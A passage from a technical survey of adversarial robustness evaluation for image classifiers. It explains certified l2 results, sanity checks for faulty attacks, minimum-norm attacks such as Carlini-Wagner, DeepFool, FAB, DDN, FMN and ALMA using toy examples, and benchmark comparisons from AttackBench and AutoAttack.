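Researchers have since certified larger shares of images. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing currently give the best certified results for l2. The Lipschitz figures in the table come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), and the smoothing figures come from Sun and colleagues' tests of an earlier method with fixed noise. Each smoothing figure is the best result among the tested noise levels at that radius.

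| Data | Radius | Lipschitz network | Smoothed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 68.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | – | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | – | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | – | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | 2 | – | 24.0% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the Lipschitz network. But each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong and applies only to a model that classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image. Hu and colleagues got their ImageNet figures from networks with about two billion parameters, one trained for each radius. Their CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and was also trained on artificially generated images. Neither paper reports attack results alongside these figures, so the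 figures give only the lower end of the bracket.

### Checks when there is no proof

Most models have no useful certificate, so testers look for signs that an attack is broken. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collected many of the standard checks. In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues proposed ways to detect some faults in attacks automatically.

The simplest check is to enlarge the radius until the ball covers every valid image. As the previous section explained, an attack on an ordinary classifier should then succeed on every image. If it doesn't, the cause may be a gradient of zero, a bug or too few steps. For example, 40 steps of size 0.01 can't take the search further than 0.4 from the image, however large the ball is. Passing this check is little evidence that the search works at smaller radii. In toy B, the gradient search passes because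 it succeeds at every radius from 1.5 upwards, but it misses the errors at radius 1.2.

A related check is to run the attack at increasing radii and see whether success ever falls. An attack that finds an error at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1 has certainly missed one. The results should be compared image by image, because the overall success rate doesn't change if five images switch from success to failure and five others switch the other way. The runs also have to be independent, because carrying successful perturbations over to larger radii hides the failures. The check can't detect an attack that misses the same error at every radius up to some point, as the toy B search does between 1 and 1.5.

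Inspecting the gradients can show why a search is stuck. The tester counts how many are zero or undefined, and compares the rest with the actual change in the loss after a small step. This reveals coding errors and masked gradients, where the model has adversarial inputs but its gradients don't lead to them. A step that is too small can hide the problem. If the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) first rounds each pixel of (0.7, 0.9) to the nearest tenth, its gradient is zero. A step of 0.001 doesn't change the loss either, so the comparison finds no discrepancy, although darkening the first pixel by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.3. If a model adds random noise to its input, the gradient changes from one call to the next, and the tester has to average several. Even accurate gradients can lead to the wrong class, as in toy B.

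A search may also fail because of the attack's code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* finds that Auto-PGD scores 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another, on a scale where 100% matches the best results of all the attacks tested. The cause can be a detail such as the choice of loss or the number of restarts. Some implementations crash under certain conditions or mix up class labels. Others return the last perturbation they tried instead of the best one, so a run can find an adversarial example, move away from it and report failure. Running a second implementation and checking every intermediate image reveals such faults, but two correct implementations of the same attack share its weaknesses.

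Gradient-free attacks are a more independent comparison because they use only the model's outputs. If one finds an error where a gradient attack found none, the gradient attack has failed. They work well against masked gradients, as in the rounding example, where random changes of 0.1 or more soon show which way the loss falls. AutoAttack includes a random search, Square Attack, partly for this purpose.

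Random sampling also solves the two-dimensional toy B. At radius 1.2, the model misclassifies about 4% of the disc, so 100 random points almost always include an error. With thousands of pixel values, random sampling fails for the same reason as random restarts. Another kind of gradient-free attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original, using only the model's labels. In toy B it has to start from an example of class 2, because from an example of class 1 it may settle on the boundary at distance 1.5.

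## How do minimum-norm attacks work?

A ball-constrained attack can meet its size limit by shortening δ, but a minimum-norm attack has to make the model err. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that no simple projection can enforce this condition. Some attacks turn it into a penalty, while others replace the decision boundary with a flat approximation, take ball-constrained steps while changing the radius, or use general methods for constrained optimisation. All of them search locally, so the distance they return can be much larger than ε*.

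### Penalties

Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the cross-entropy for the target class, and searched over the weight. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and can keep pixels within their valid range. They noted that the method is exact if the loss is convex but only approximate for neural networks.

Carlini and Wagner square the size and put the weight c on a clipped loss. The untargeted form of their problem is

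minimise ‖δ‖² + c·max(L(x + δ), 0).

Toy B from the third section shows why they clip the loss at zero. Its true class always scores 0, class 1 scores x₁ − 1.5, class 2 scores 8x₂ − 8, and the nearest error to the origin is (0, 1). Suppose the penalty used L itself. Moving a distance d towards class 1 would cost d² + c(1.5 − d), which is lowest at d = c/2. Moving towards class 2 would cost d² + c(8 − 8d), which is lowest at d = 4c. The lowest costs in the two directions are 1.5c − c²/4 and 8c − 16c², and they are equal when c is about 0.41. At that weight the best perturbation jumps from size 0.21 to size 1.65:

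| Weight c | Best perturbation, raw loss | Best perturbation, clipped loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | (0.20, 0), model right | (0.20, 0), model right |
| 0.42 | (0, 1.68), model wrong | (0.21, 0), model right |
| 0.80 | (0, 3.2), model wrong | (0, 1), on the boundary |
| 5 | (0, 20), model wrong | (0, 1), on the boundary |

No weight on the raw loss gives a perturbation of size 1. The lowest loss in the ball, V(ε), falls eight times faster beyond a radius of about 0.93, so any weight large enough to justify a perturbation of size 1 also justifies a larger one. Clipping the loss removes the reward for going past the boundary, so once the weight c exceeds 3 − √5 (about 0.76), the best perturbation is (0, 1) however large c becomes.

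This assumes a perfect minimiser. Gradient descent from the origin moves towards class 1, as it did inside the ball. It stops at (c/2, 0) when c is below 3 and at (1.5, 0) when c is 3 or more, so a search over c returns a distance of 1.5. Carlini and Wagner's attack is targeted, so running it for every wrong class avoids this problem. The run for class 2 reaches (0, 1) at any c of at least 0.25.

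The two runs need very different weights. If a linear loss starts at g and falls at a rate s, the smallest successful weight is 2g/s², which is 3 for class 1 and 0.25 for class 2. Multiplying all the scores by ten divides this weight by ten without moving the boundary. The best weight also varied widely when Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the attack on real MNIST models, from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed larger weights, which follows from the formula if their scores change more slowly.

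If the weight c on the loss is too small, the model still classifies the input correctly. If c is too large, gradient descent can end at a misclassified input far from the original, even with a clipped loss. Carlini and Wagner explain that this happens because the first steps reduce the loss without limiting the perturbation's size. They therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. On MNIST, this gave a distance within 5% of the distance for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

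"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven losses, and the worst gave perturbations about three times as large as the best. Some of the weaker losses depend on the softmax value of the target class, which barely changes near the original image. For one of these, the gradient's length was about 2⁻²⁰ at the start and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example, so a weight on the loss large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. Differences between logits change more evenly, so one weight can serve for the whole search.

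To keep pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner replace each one with ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise w instead. Clipping the pixels after every step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them inside the objective can leave a pixel far outside its range, where its gradient is zero and the optimiser can't bring it back. But with their preferred loss, clipping after every step did about as well on MNIST as the change of variables (mean distances of 1.95 and 1.94 for the easiest target class).

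The main drawback of the attack is the amount of computation it needs. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each value. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran a common shorter version with nine values of c and early stopping. It still took about 54,000 gradients per MNIST image and over 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images. Limiting the attack to 100 steps at a single value of c reduced its success rate on MNIST from 100% to 31.7% for the hardest target class of each image.

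### Flat approximations of the boundary

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the model as linear at the current point and moves to where the linear model's boundary would be. With two classes, the step from the point xᵢ is

−L(xᵢ)∇L(xᵢ)/‖∇L(xᵢ)‖².

Each DeepFool step has length L(xᵢ)/‖∇L(xᵢ)‖, which would be the exact distance to the boundary if the classifier were linear. With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing its score gap by the length of that gap's gradient, then steps towards the class with the smallest estimate. It repeats this from the new point until the label changes. In toy B the estimates are 1.5/1 and 8/8, so DeepFool chooses class 2 and reaches (0, 1) in one step. It avoids the trap because it compares estimated distances, whereas gradient descent on L follows whichever wrong class has the higher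 score.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the two-class method with Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. Newton's method finds a point on the boundary, but nothing in it favours the nearest one. A second example, toy C, shows the difference. It has two classes and the loss

L(δ) = max(20 − 20δ₁, 10 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂).

At the origin the loss is 20 and its gradient is (−20, 0), so DeepFool steps to (1, 0). The other expression is now larger, so the loss is 7 and the gradient is (−3, −4). The next step adds 7/25 of (3, 4) and reaches the boundary at (1.84, 1.12), which is 2.15 from the origin. The nearest error is at (1.2, 1.6), a distance of 2. DeepFool keeps all of its first step, even though the approximation behind it no longer holds.

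The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) corrects this by also measuring from the original image. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, each iteration computes the flat boundary at the current point xᵢ and finds two points on it: the closest to xᵢ, which is where DeepFool would go, and the closest to the original x. Apart from a small overshoot, the next point is a weighted average of the two,

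xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − a)·P(xᵢ) + a·P(x),

where P is the projection onto the flat boundary. The weight a is dᵢ/(dᵢ + d), with dᵢ and d the distances from xᵢ and x to that boundary, up to a fixed maximum. The approximation is most reliable near xᵢ, so the maximum stops the attack from relying too heavily on the distant projection P(x).

Whenever FAB finds an error, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original image x and continues from there. In toy C, at the iteration where DeepFool reaches (1.84, 1.12), FAB with a maximum weight of 0.1 reaches (1.78, 1.17), which is 2.13 from x. Moving back and projecting again reduces the distance to 2.08, and nine more rounds reduce it to 2.002 as the attack moves along the boundary towards the point closest to x. At the end, FAB uses three more forward passes to look for a closer boundary crossing on the line between its best error and x.

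FAB also handles the pixel range more precisely. DeepFool moves to the flat boundary and then clips, which can take it off the boundary again. For the image (0.3, 0.9) from the first section, where w = (3, 4) and b = −1.5, clipping changes the step from (−0.36, −0.48) to (−0.30, −0.48), and the loss is still 0.18. FAB finds the step to the closest point that is both on the flat boundary and inside the box, (−0.30, −0.525), in one calculation that takes about as long as sorting the pixels. If the flat boundary doesn't pass through the box, FAB moves to the point in the box nearest to the boundary.

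Neither attack needs a step size, because the score gap and the gradient determine how far to move. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the gap and the gradient equally, so FAB returns the same adversarial example. This helps on models whose large scores make cross-entropy's gradient vanish.

FAB needs a gradient for every class at each iteration. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, counted 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes for 100 iterations with ten classes. This becomes impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they used a targeted version that considers one wrong class per run. DeepFool usually stops sooner, after an average of 25 gradient computations per CIFAR-10 image in tests by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues. However, its perturbations can be much larger than necessary. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, DeepFool's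 median distance was 5.29, while the median was 1.83 when the smallest distance from three attacks, including DeepFool, was taken for each image.

A linear approximation can also make an attack target the wrong class. Suppose class 2's score in toy B stayed at −8 until x₂ = 0.5, then rose by 16 per unit. The nearest error would still be (0, 1), but the gradient of class 2's score would be zero at the origin, and the estimated distance to class 2 would be infinite. DeepFool and FAB would both move towards class 1 and return a distance of 1.5. FAB can restart from random points around the image, at half the distance of the nearest error found so far, but this helps only if one of those points has x₂ > 0.5, where class 2's score rises.

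The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* also follows the boundary, but starts from an image that the model already gets wrong. According to Pintor and colleagues, it converges in relatively few steps, but each step involves solving an optimisation problem that takes a fair amount of computation.

### A radius that changes at every step

The next group of attacks takes ball-constrained steps inside a minimum-norm search. After each gradient step, these attacks check whether the model errs and adjust the radius. Bisection on the radius, described in the second section, instead completes an attack at each radius before choosing the next.

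Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, starts with a radius of 1 and repeats four operations:

1. Add α times the gradient of cross-entropy, scaled to length 1, to δ.
2. Multiply the radius by 0.95 if the previous image was adversarial, and by 1.05 if it wasn't.
3. Rescale δ so that its size equals the new radius.
4. Clip the pixels to their valid range and round them to the 256 brightness levels.

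The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run, and DDN returns the smallest adversarial perturbation it found. The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, and whether the current image fools the model determines its size, so there is no penalty weight to search for. Scaling the gradient to length 1 matters because cross-entropy can grow by several orders of magnitude between the original image and a misclassified one. The factor of 0.95 suits a run of 100 steps because it lets the radius shrink from 1 to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that survives rounding.

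The two-pixel image (0.7, 0.9) from the first section, where w = (3, 4) and b = −2.7, has a loss of 3 and a minimum distance of 0.6. If we ignore the rounding, DDN's radius first grows to 1.05, then shrinks by 5% per step until it reaches 0.597, where the attack fails. The attack then alternates between success and failure. One increase and one decrease together multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful radii fall slowly from 0.627 and reach 0.601 at step 47.

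The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, makes a better first guess. Until it finds an error, it sets the radius to

‖δ‖ + L(x + δ)/‖∇L(x + δ)‖,

the current size plus DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance. For the two-pixel image this is 0 + 3/5 = 0.6, which is exact because the loss is linear. In toy C the first estimate is 1, and the estimate at (1, 0) is 1 + 7/5 = 2.4, so FMN needs later steps to correct it.

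Once FMN has found an error, it multiplies the radius by 1 − γ after a success and by 1 + γ after a failure. After a success, it also keeps the radius no larger than its best perturbation so far. The factor γ follows a cosine schedule,

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

which takes it smoothly from γ₀ at the start to a smaller γ_K at the last step, K. The alternation around the boundary therefore dies down, whereas DDN's continues at the same 5%. FMN also uses the gradient of L instead of cross-entropy, and lets δ lie inside the ball instead of always stretching it to the surface.

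A failed step matters less in DDN and FMN than in bisection. If the solver misses an error in one ball, bisection permanently discards every smaller radius, whereas DDN and FMN increase the radius by only a few per cent and can reduce it again later. This correction works as long as the direction of δ is still improving and enough steps remain. Late in an FMN run γ is small, so a radius that is still far too large will remain too large.

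Both attacks can fall into the trap in toy B because they take the same gradient steps as a ball-constrained attack. FMN's first estimate from the origin is 1.5, the distance to class 1, and its later steps stay on the axis towards that class. DDN also ends close to (1.5, 0). FMN can instead start from an example of another class, in which case it first takes ten bisection steps along the line to the original image to get close to the boundary. Starting from an example of class 2 at (0, 3) leads almost directly to (0, 1), but starting from (3, 0) leads back to (1.5, 0).

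In 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* applied the same idea to Auto-PGD, the adaptive ball-constrained attack in AutoAttack. The new version, APGDmin, keeps Auto-PGD's momentum and its scheduled checks on progress. It sets the first radius from the linear estimate, shrinks it towards the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far after a success, and expands it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. Some checks also halve the step size and return the search to the best adversarial example found. One APGDmin run therefore replaces a series of Auto-PGD runs at different radii.

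### Tuning FMN

FMN still needs a step size, a loss and a rule for combining gradients, and the best choices differ between models. A poor choice makes the measured distances too large, so the model looks more robust than it is. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) therefore rebuilds the attack so that a tester can change each part separately. The options include different losses, optimisers with momentum, and schedules for reducing the step size.

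They choose the settings by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the result depends on them. For each combination of loss, optimiser and schedule, the procedure is:

1. Run FMN on a set of validation images with several randomly chosen settings, and record the median distance for each.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. For any new setting, this model predicts a median distance and how uncertain the prediction is.
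3. Run FMN with a setting that looks promising, either because its predicted distance is small or because the prediction is very uncertain.
4. Add the result to the data and repeat from the second step until the trials run out.

The setting with the smallest median distance is the best for that combination. Each distance is an upper bound on ε*, so no setting can underestimate it, and a smaller median on the validation images is always more accurate.

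Mura and colleagues tested the method on 12 robust models, where it found smaller perturbations than the attacks they compared it with. They also dropped FMN's initial distance estimate, which would need an extra gradient whenever the attack uses a loss other than L. In their preliminary tests, the estimate seemed to save queries early on but hardly affect the final distance.

Tuning adds computation, because every trial is a full attack on the validation images. Three losses, two optimisers and two schedules would give 12 combinations, and 30 trials for each would take 360 attacks. A tester has to repeat the search for each new model. Tuning also can't make up for a bad starting point. In toy B, no step size or schedule for plain gradient steps on L takes FMN from the origin to class 2.

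### Multipliers

A penalty method uses a fixed weight for a whole run, then tries another. Multiplier methods adjust the weight during the run. *PDPGD* (2021) starts from the Lagrangian, which for a squared size is

‖δ‖² + μL(x + δ), with μ ≥ 0,

and treats the search as a game between two players. One changes δ to make this expression smaller, and the other changes μ to make it larger. In the simplest version, each step moves δ against the gradient and adds a multiple of L to μ. The multiplier rises while the model is right, which pushes δ towards the boundary, and falls once the model is wrong, which lets δ shrink. The l2 version goes by the name primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD). For norms such as l1 and l∞, which aren't smooth, the paper adds a separate operation to handle the norm.

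If the loss is convex, the two players can settle at the minimum-norm solution, as they do in toy C at (1.2, 1.6), with μ = 0.8. In toy B, with the raw loss, μ has the same role as the weight c, and no value of μ makes (0, 1) the best perturbation. If the first player always found the exact minimum, δ would keep jumping between about 0.21 and 1.65 as μ crossed 0.41. With small gradient steps from the origin, δ moves towards class 1 and settles at (1.5, 0), where μ = 3.

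The augmented Lagrangian method for adversarial attacks (ALMA), by Rony, Granger and colleagues, replaces μL with a curved penalty. For a loss of y, the penalty is

P(y) = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0, and μy/(1 − ρy) if y < 0.

The penalty's slope at the boundary is μ, as in the ordinary Lagrangian. The penalty rises more and more steeply on the side where the model is right but never falls below −μ/ρ on the other side, so a confident error can lower the objective only by a limited amount. This is similar to Carlini and Wagner's clipping, except that the curve is smooth at zero. Applying this penalty to L in toy B with μ = 0.25 and ρ = 2 puts the lowest point exactly at (0, 1), which the ordinary Lagrangian can't do.

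A textbook augmented Lagrangian method minimises the whole expression almost completely before it updates μ. Rony, Granger and colleagues found this too slow for attacks, so ALMA updates δ and μ at every step. The proposed new μ is the slope of P at the current loss. This slope is greater than the old μ when the model classifies the input correctly and smaller when it doesn't. The proposals can jump sharply between steps, and a jump in μ pushes δ outwards, so ALMA averages them over time. In a run of 1,000 steps, the new μ is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the proposal. For one MNIST digit, this averaging reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

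Every ten steps, ALMA also checks whether it has found an error. If it hasn't and the loss has fallen by less than 5% since the last check, it multiplies ρ by 1.2. A larger ρ makes an error easier to find but tends to increase the final distance. The step size stays constant until the first error, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value as the attack refines the result. ALMA sets the initial step size separately for each image so that the first move has a chosen length, typically about a tenth of the distance the tester expects.

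ALMA needs no outer search over weights. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the tests used 100 or 1,000 steps. The method also works with distances that have no simple projection, such as measures of perceived colour difference. ALMA replaces L with a version of the difference of logits ratio from the third section to limit its dependence on the scale of the scores. The benefit of adapting the weight was clearest on an MNIST model called CROWN-IBP, where Carlini and Wagner's attack found errors for only 3% of images and the 1,000-step ALMA found one for every image.

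### A general solver

Liang and colleagues use PyGRANSO, a general program for constrained optimisation that can handle functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks. Their stopping test in the third section relies on this solver. For the l2 problem, PyGRANSO minimises ‖δ‖ subject to L(x + δ) ≤ 0 and the pixel range. At each iteration it builds a quadratic model of the problem from gradients and an estimate of the curvature, uses the model to choose a direction, and tries different step lengths until one makes enough progress. The user doesn't have to set a step size or a penalty weight.

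Each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image has a lower and an upper limit, and these 6,144 separate conditions slow the solver down. Liang and colleagues combine them into one condition by squaring the amount by which each value falls outside its limits, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The result is zero exactly when every pixel is valid. The combined condition has a kink at zero, which would cause problems for many solvers but not for PyGRANSO.

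To reduce the dependence on the starting point, Liang and colleagues run the solver from ten random starts for 50 iterations each on CIFAR-10. They then continue from the start that gave the smallest valid perturbation, or the smallest constraint violation if none was valid, for up to 4,000 iterations. For the l2 minimum-norm problem, this was faster on average than FAB with AutoAttack's default of five runs of 100 iterations. That default may be too short for FAB, since its best result often came later when they allowed it more iterations.

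PyGRANSO returns its answer with the constraint violation and the stationarity, the two measures used in the stopping test. Stationarity is the estimated error in the optimality condition. The tolerance of 0.01 allows a small positive loss, so the model may still classify the returned image correctly. A tester should check the image with a forward pass before treating its distance as the distance to an error. Any small violations of the pixel range should be corrected before this check, because clipping the pixels changes the loss. In toy B, the stationarity measure is zero at both (1.5, 0) and (0, 1).

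### Why every distance is an upper bound

These attacks can miss a closer error, so each distance they return is only an upper bound on ε*. A tester has to measure the distance and check the label after clipping and rounding, because the bound applies to the final image.

The two toys show that the attacks overestimate in different places. The table gives the distance at which each untargeted method settles from the origin, assuming small steps, a large enough budget and no random restarts:

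| Method | Toy B (true distance 1) | Toy C (true distance 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped penalty with gradient descent | 1.5 | 2 |
| DeepFool | 1 | 2.15 |
| FAB | 1 | 2 |
| DDN and FMN | 1.5 | 2 |
| PDGD and ALMA | 1.5 | 2 |

FAB gives the right answer in both cases only because each wrong class in toy B has a constant gradient. In the variant where class 2's score is flat at first, FAB also returns 1.5.

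Since all the distances are upper bounds, a tester can run several attacks from several starting points and keep the smallest distance for each image. *Adversarial Frontiers* used this property to divide 12,000 queries per image under l2 among PDGD, ALMA and two versions of APGDmin with different losses. It repeatedly picked the most useful addition per query, which resulted in 3,300 queries for untargeted runs from the original image, 4,000 for random restarts and 4,700 for runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

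## How close do attacks come to the true minimum distance?

For most neural networks, nobody knows the minimum distance ε*, because exact verification takes too much computation. Researchers instead compare the distance an attack finds for each image with the smallest distance found by any attack in a large pool. On a scale where 100% means matching the pool's smallest distances, the best single l2 attacks score above 90%, and well-chosen groups of attacks score above 99%. These scores can't show whether every attack in the pool missed a closer adversarial example.

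### Scoring an attack against a pool

Cinà and colleagues use the smallest distances in the pool to define a score called optimality, based on areas under robustness curves. An attack's curve starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered images, ρ, and drops each time the radius reaches a distance at which the attack found an error. The pool's curve does the same with the smallest distances. Let ε₀ be the radius at which the pool's curve reaches zero, and let A and A* be the areas under the attack's curve and the pool's curve up to ε₀. Then

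optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

The product ρε₀ is the area that would remain if an attack found no errors within ε₀. The score is therefore the area the attack removes divided by the area the pool removes. It is 0 if the attack finds no errors within ε₀ and 1 if the attack's curve matches the pool's.

The area under a curve up to ε₀ is also the average distance over all images, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. This makes the score easy to work out by hand. Suppose the pool consists of two attacks, P and Q, and the model already gets the first of five images wrong:

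| | Attack P | Attack Q | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Image 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Image 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Image 5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Area up to ε₀ = 2 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Optimality | 89.5% | 81.6% | 100% |

Here ρ is 0.8, so ρε₀ is 1.6, and P's optimality is (1.6 − 0.92)/(1.6 − 0.84), or 89.5%. Running both attacks gives a better result than running P alone because neither attack is best on every image.

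Q's extra 0.3 on image 5 doesn't lower its score, because both distances count as 2. The score penalises extra distance least on images where the model is most robust. A single outlier can also raise every attack's score. If the distances for image 5 were 4.0 and 4.3, P's optimality would rise to 95.9%, although P would be no closer to the best distance on any image. A gap of a few points can therefore hide large differences on individual images.

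The more serious limitation is that attacks can share a weakness. In toy B from the third section, gradient searches from the origin find an error at distance 1.5 and miss the one at distance 1. If a pool contained only such searches, its best distance would be 1.5.

### AttackBench

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the original code. Of these, 42 were l2 attacks. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including an undefended model for each dataset. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 steps with one forward and one backward pass each. They call the score on one model local optimality and the average over several models global optimality.

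To avoid changing the attacks' code, the benchmark wraps the model in a program that counts queries and records the closest adversarial input found so far, which determines the score. Once an attack has used up its queries, the wrapper returns correct answers and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without making further progress. For attacks that search inside a fixed ball, the benchmark uses the radius search described in the fourth section.

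These are the l2 scores on CIFAR-10 for the five leading attacks and two others from the previous section. Where an attack has several implementations, the table gives one of the best:

| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | Hidden gradients | Training with extra data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 96.6% | 92.9% |
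| Auto-PGD | 97.9% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 92.8% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 98.9% | 78.6% | 92.0% | 93.9% | 97.5% | 92.2% |
| PDGD | 97.9% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| FMN | 97.5% | 85.2% | 93.7% | 81.2% | 96.4% | 90.8% |
| ALMA | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.5% | 37.6% | 98.4% | 76.0% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 95.6% | 75.4% |

DDN, a minimum-norm attack, tied with Auto-PGD, which is constrained to a ball and reaches small distances only through the radius search. On ImageNet, DDN again came first, followed by targeted Auto-PGD with 98.1%.

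The averages depend heavily on the choice of models. FAB's average is low only because of the model with hidden gradients, and without that model it would be 94.0%, ahead of Auto-PGD's 92.9%. FAB found an error for 98.2% of the images on that model, but nearly all of these errors were much further from the original image than the closest known ones. ALMA has the highest score on the model trained with extra data and ties for the highest on the undefended model, but does poorly on two of the others.

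Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient and that none of the top-ranked ones keeps a fixed step size. These features appear in both families of attacks.

### Differences between implementations

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM), an early relative of PGD, averages 88.3% under l2 on CIFAR-10 in the Foolbox library and 22.6% in the ART library. ART's Auto-PGD scores 71.5%, compared with 92.9% for the original code. The larger drop for Auto-PGD in the fifth section is an l1 result. Cinà and colleagues trace that drop to ART's default of five random starts, compared with one in the original. The extra starts use up queries at the first few radii, so the search ends before it has tried smaller ones.

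On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code does badly under l2, scoring 36.2% compared with 95.9% for the version in the AdvLib library. The original maximises cross-entropy, while AdvLib's version uses the difference of logits ratio by default. The choice of loss may not explain the whole gap, because Liang and colleagues found cross-entropy slightly better than the margin loss on their ImageNet subset.

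The crashes and label errors mentioned in the fifth section occurred in the original code for the attack from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* and in one version of DeepFool. Other differences affect only running time. The radius search needs a separate radius for each image in a batch, and AdvLib is the only library that supports this. On the CIFAR-10 model trained with extra data, AdvLib's Auto-PGD took 277 seconds and the original took 709, with similar scores.

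Published scores for broken implementations may be unreliable. One version of Auto-PGD made a single forward pass per image on the undefended CIFAR-10 model and computed no gradients, so it can only have found images that the model already misclassified. Its optimality should be 0%, but the published figure is 66.2%.

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, the 2025 follow-up, summarises these results and applies them to regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, but a system that passes a test that uses a faulty attack may still be easy to fool. The paper therefore advises testers to check an attack's code before relying on its results.

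### AutoAttack's four parts

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, but the most widely used robustness test combines several. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four parts with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one untargeted run.
2. Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio, in one run for each of nine target classes.
3. FAB, also in one run for each of nine target classes.
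4. Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Each gradient run has 100 iterations, and the targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Three of them search inside the ball. The fourth, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified point and succeeds if that point is within ε of the original image, so the standard ball-constrained test already includes a minimum-norm attack.

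Croce and Hein included different kinds of attack in AutoAttack because each fails on some models. Their clearest example is an l∞ result on a defence called k-winners-take-all, which AttackBench also uses as its model with hidden gradients. FAB didn't change the model's prediction on any input it had classified correctly, so robust accuracy stayed at the clean accuracy of 79.3%. Targeted Auto-PGD reduced it to 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and all four of AutoAttack's attacks together to 18.5%.

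Croce and Hein tested five CIFAR-10 models at l2 radius 0.5 and one ImageNet model at l2 radius 3, all trained against l2 attacks. On every model, targeted Auto-PGD alone gave the same reported robust accuracy as the full AutoAttack ensemble. Robust accuracy was 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points higher under FAB alone and at least 10 points higher under Square Attack alone.

FAB has another disadvantage on models that make random choices, such as adding noise. It stops at or just beyond the decision boundary, where a small random change can restore the right answer. Croce and Hein do not use it on such models.

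### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

In July 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* compared AutoAttack with ensembles made up only of minimum-norm attacks. The test covered 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The paper used 17 of the models to choose the ensembles and the other 13 to check whether the choice worked on new models.

For l2, the pool included PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN and APGDmin, the minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. Every attack had an untargeted run and runs targeting the nine most likely wrong classes, and most also had five random restarts. The selection procedure from the previous section scored each addition by how much it raised average optimality per query, and recorded the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a tester can start with the smallest and extend it.

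The 4,000-query l2 ensemble consists of ALMA, PDGD and APGDmin with two losses, plus some restarts. DDN isn't in any of the three l2 ensembles, although it came first in AttackBench. Even a strong attack adds nothing to an ensemble if the other members already find equally close adversarial examples for the same images.

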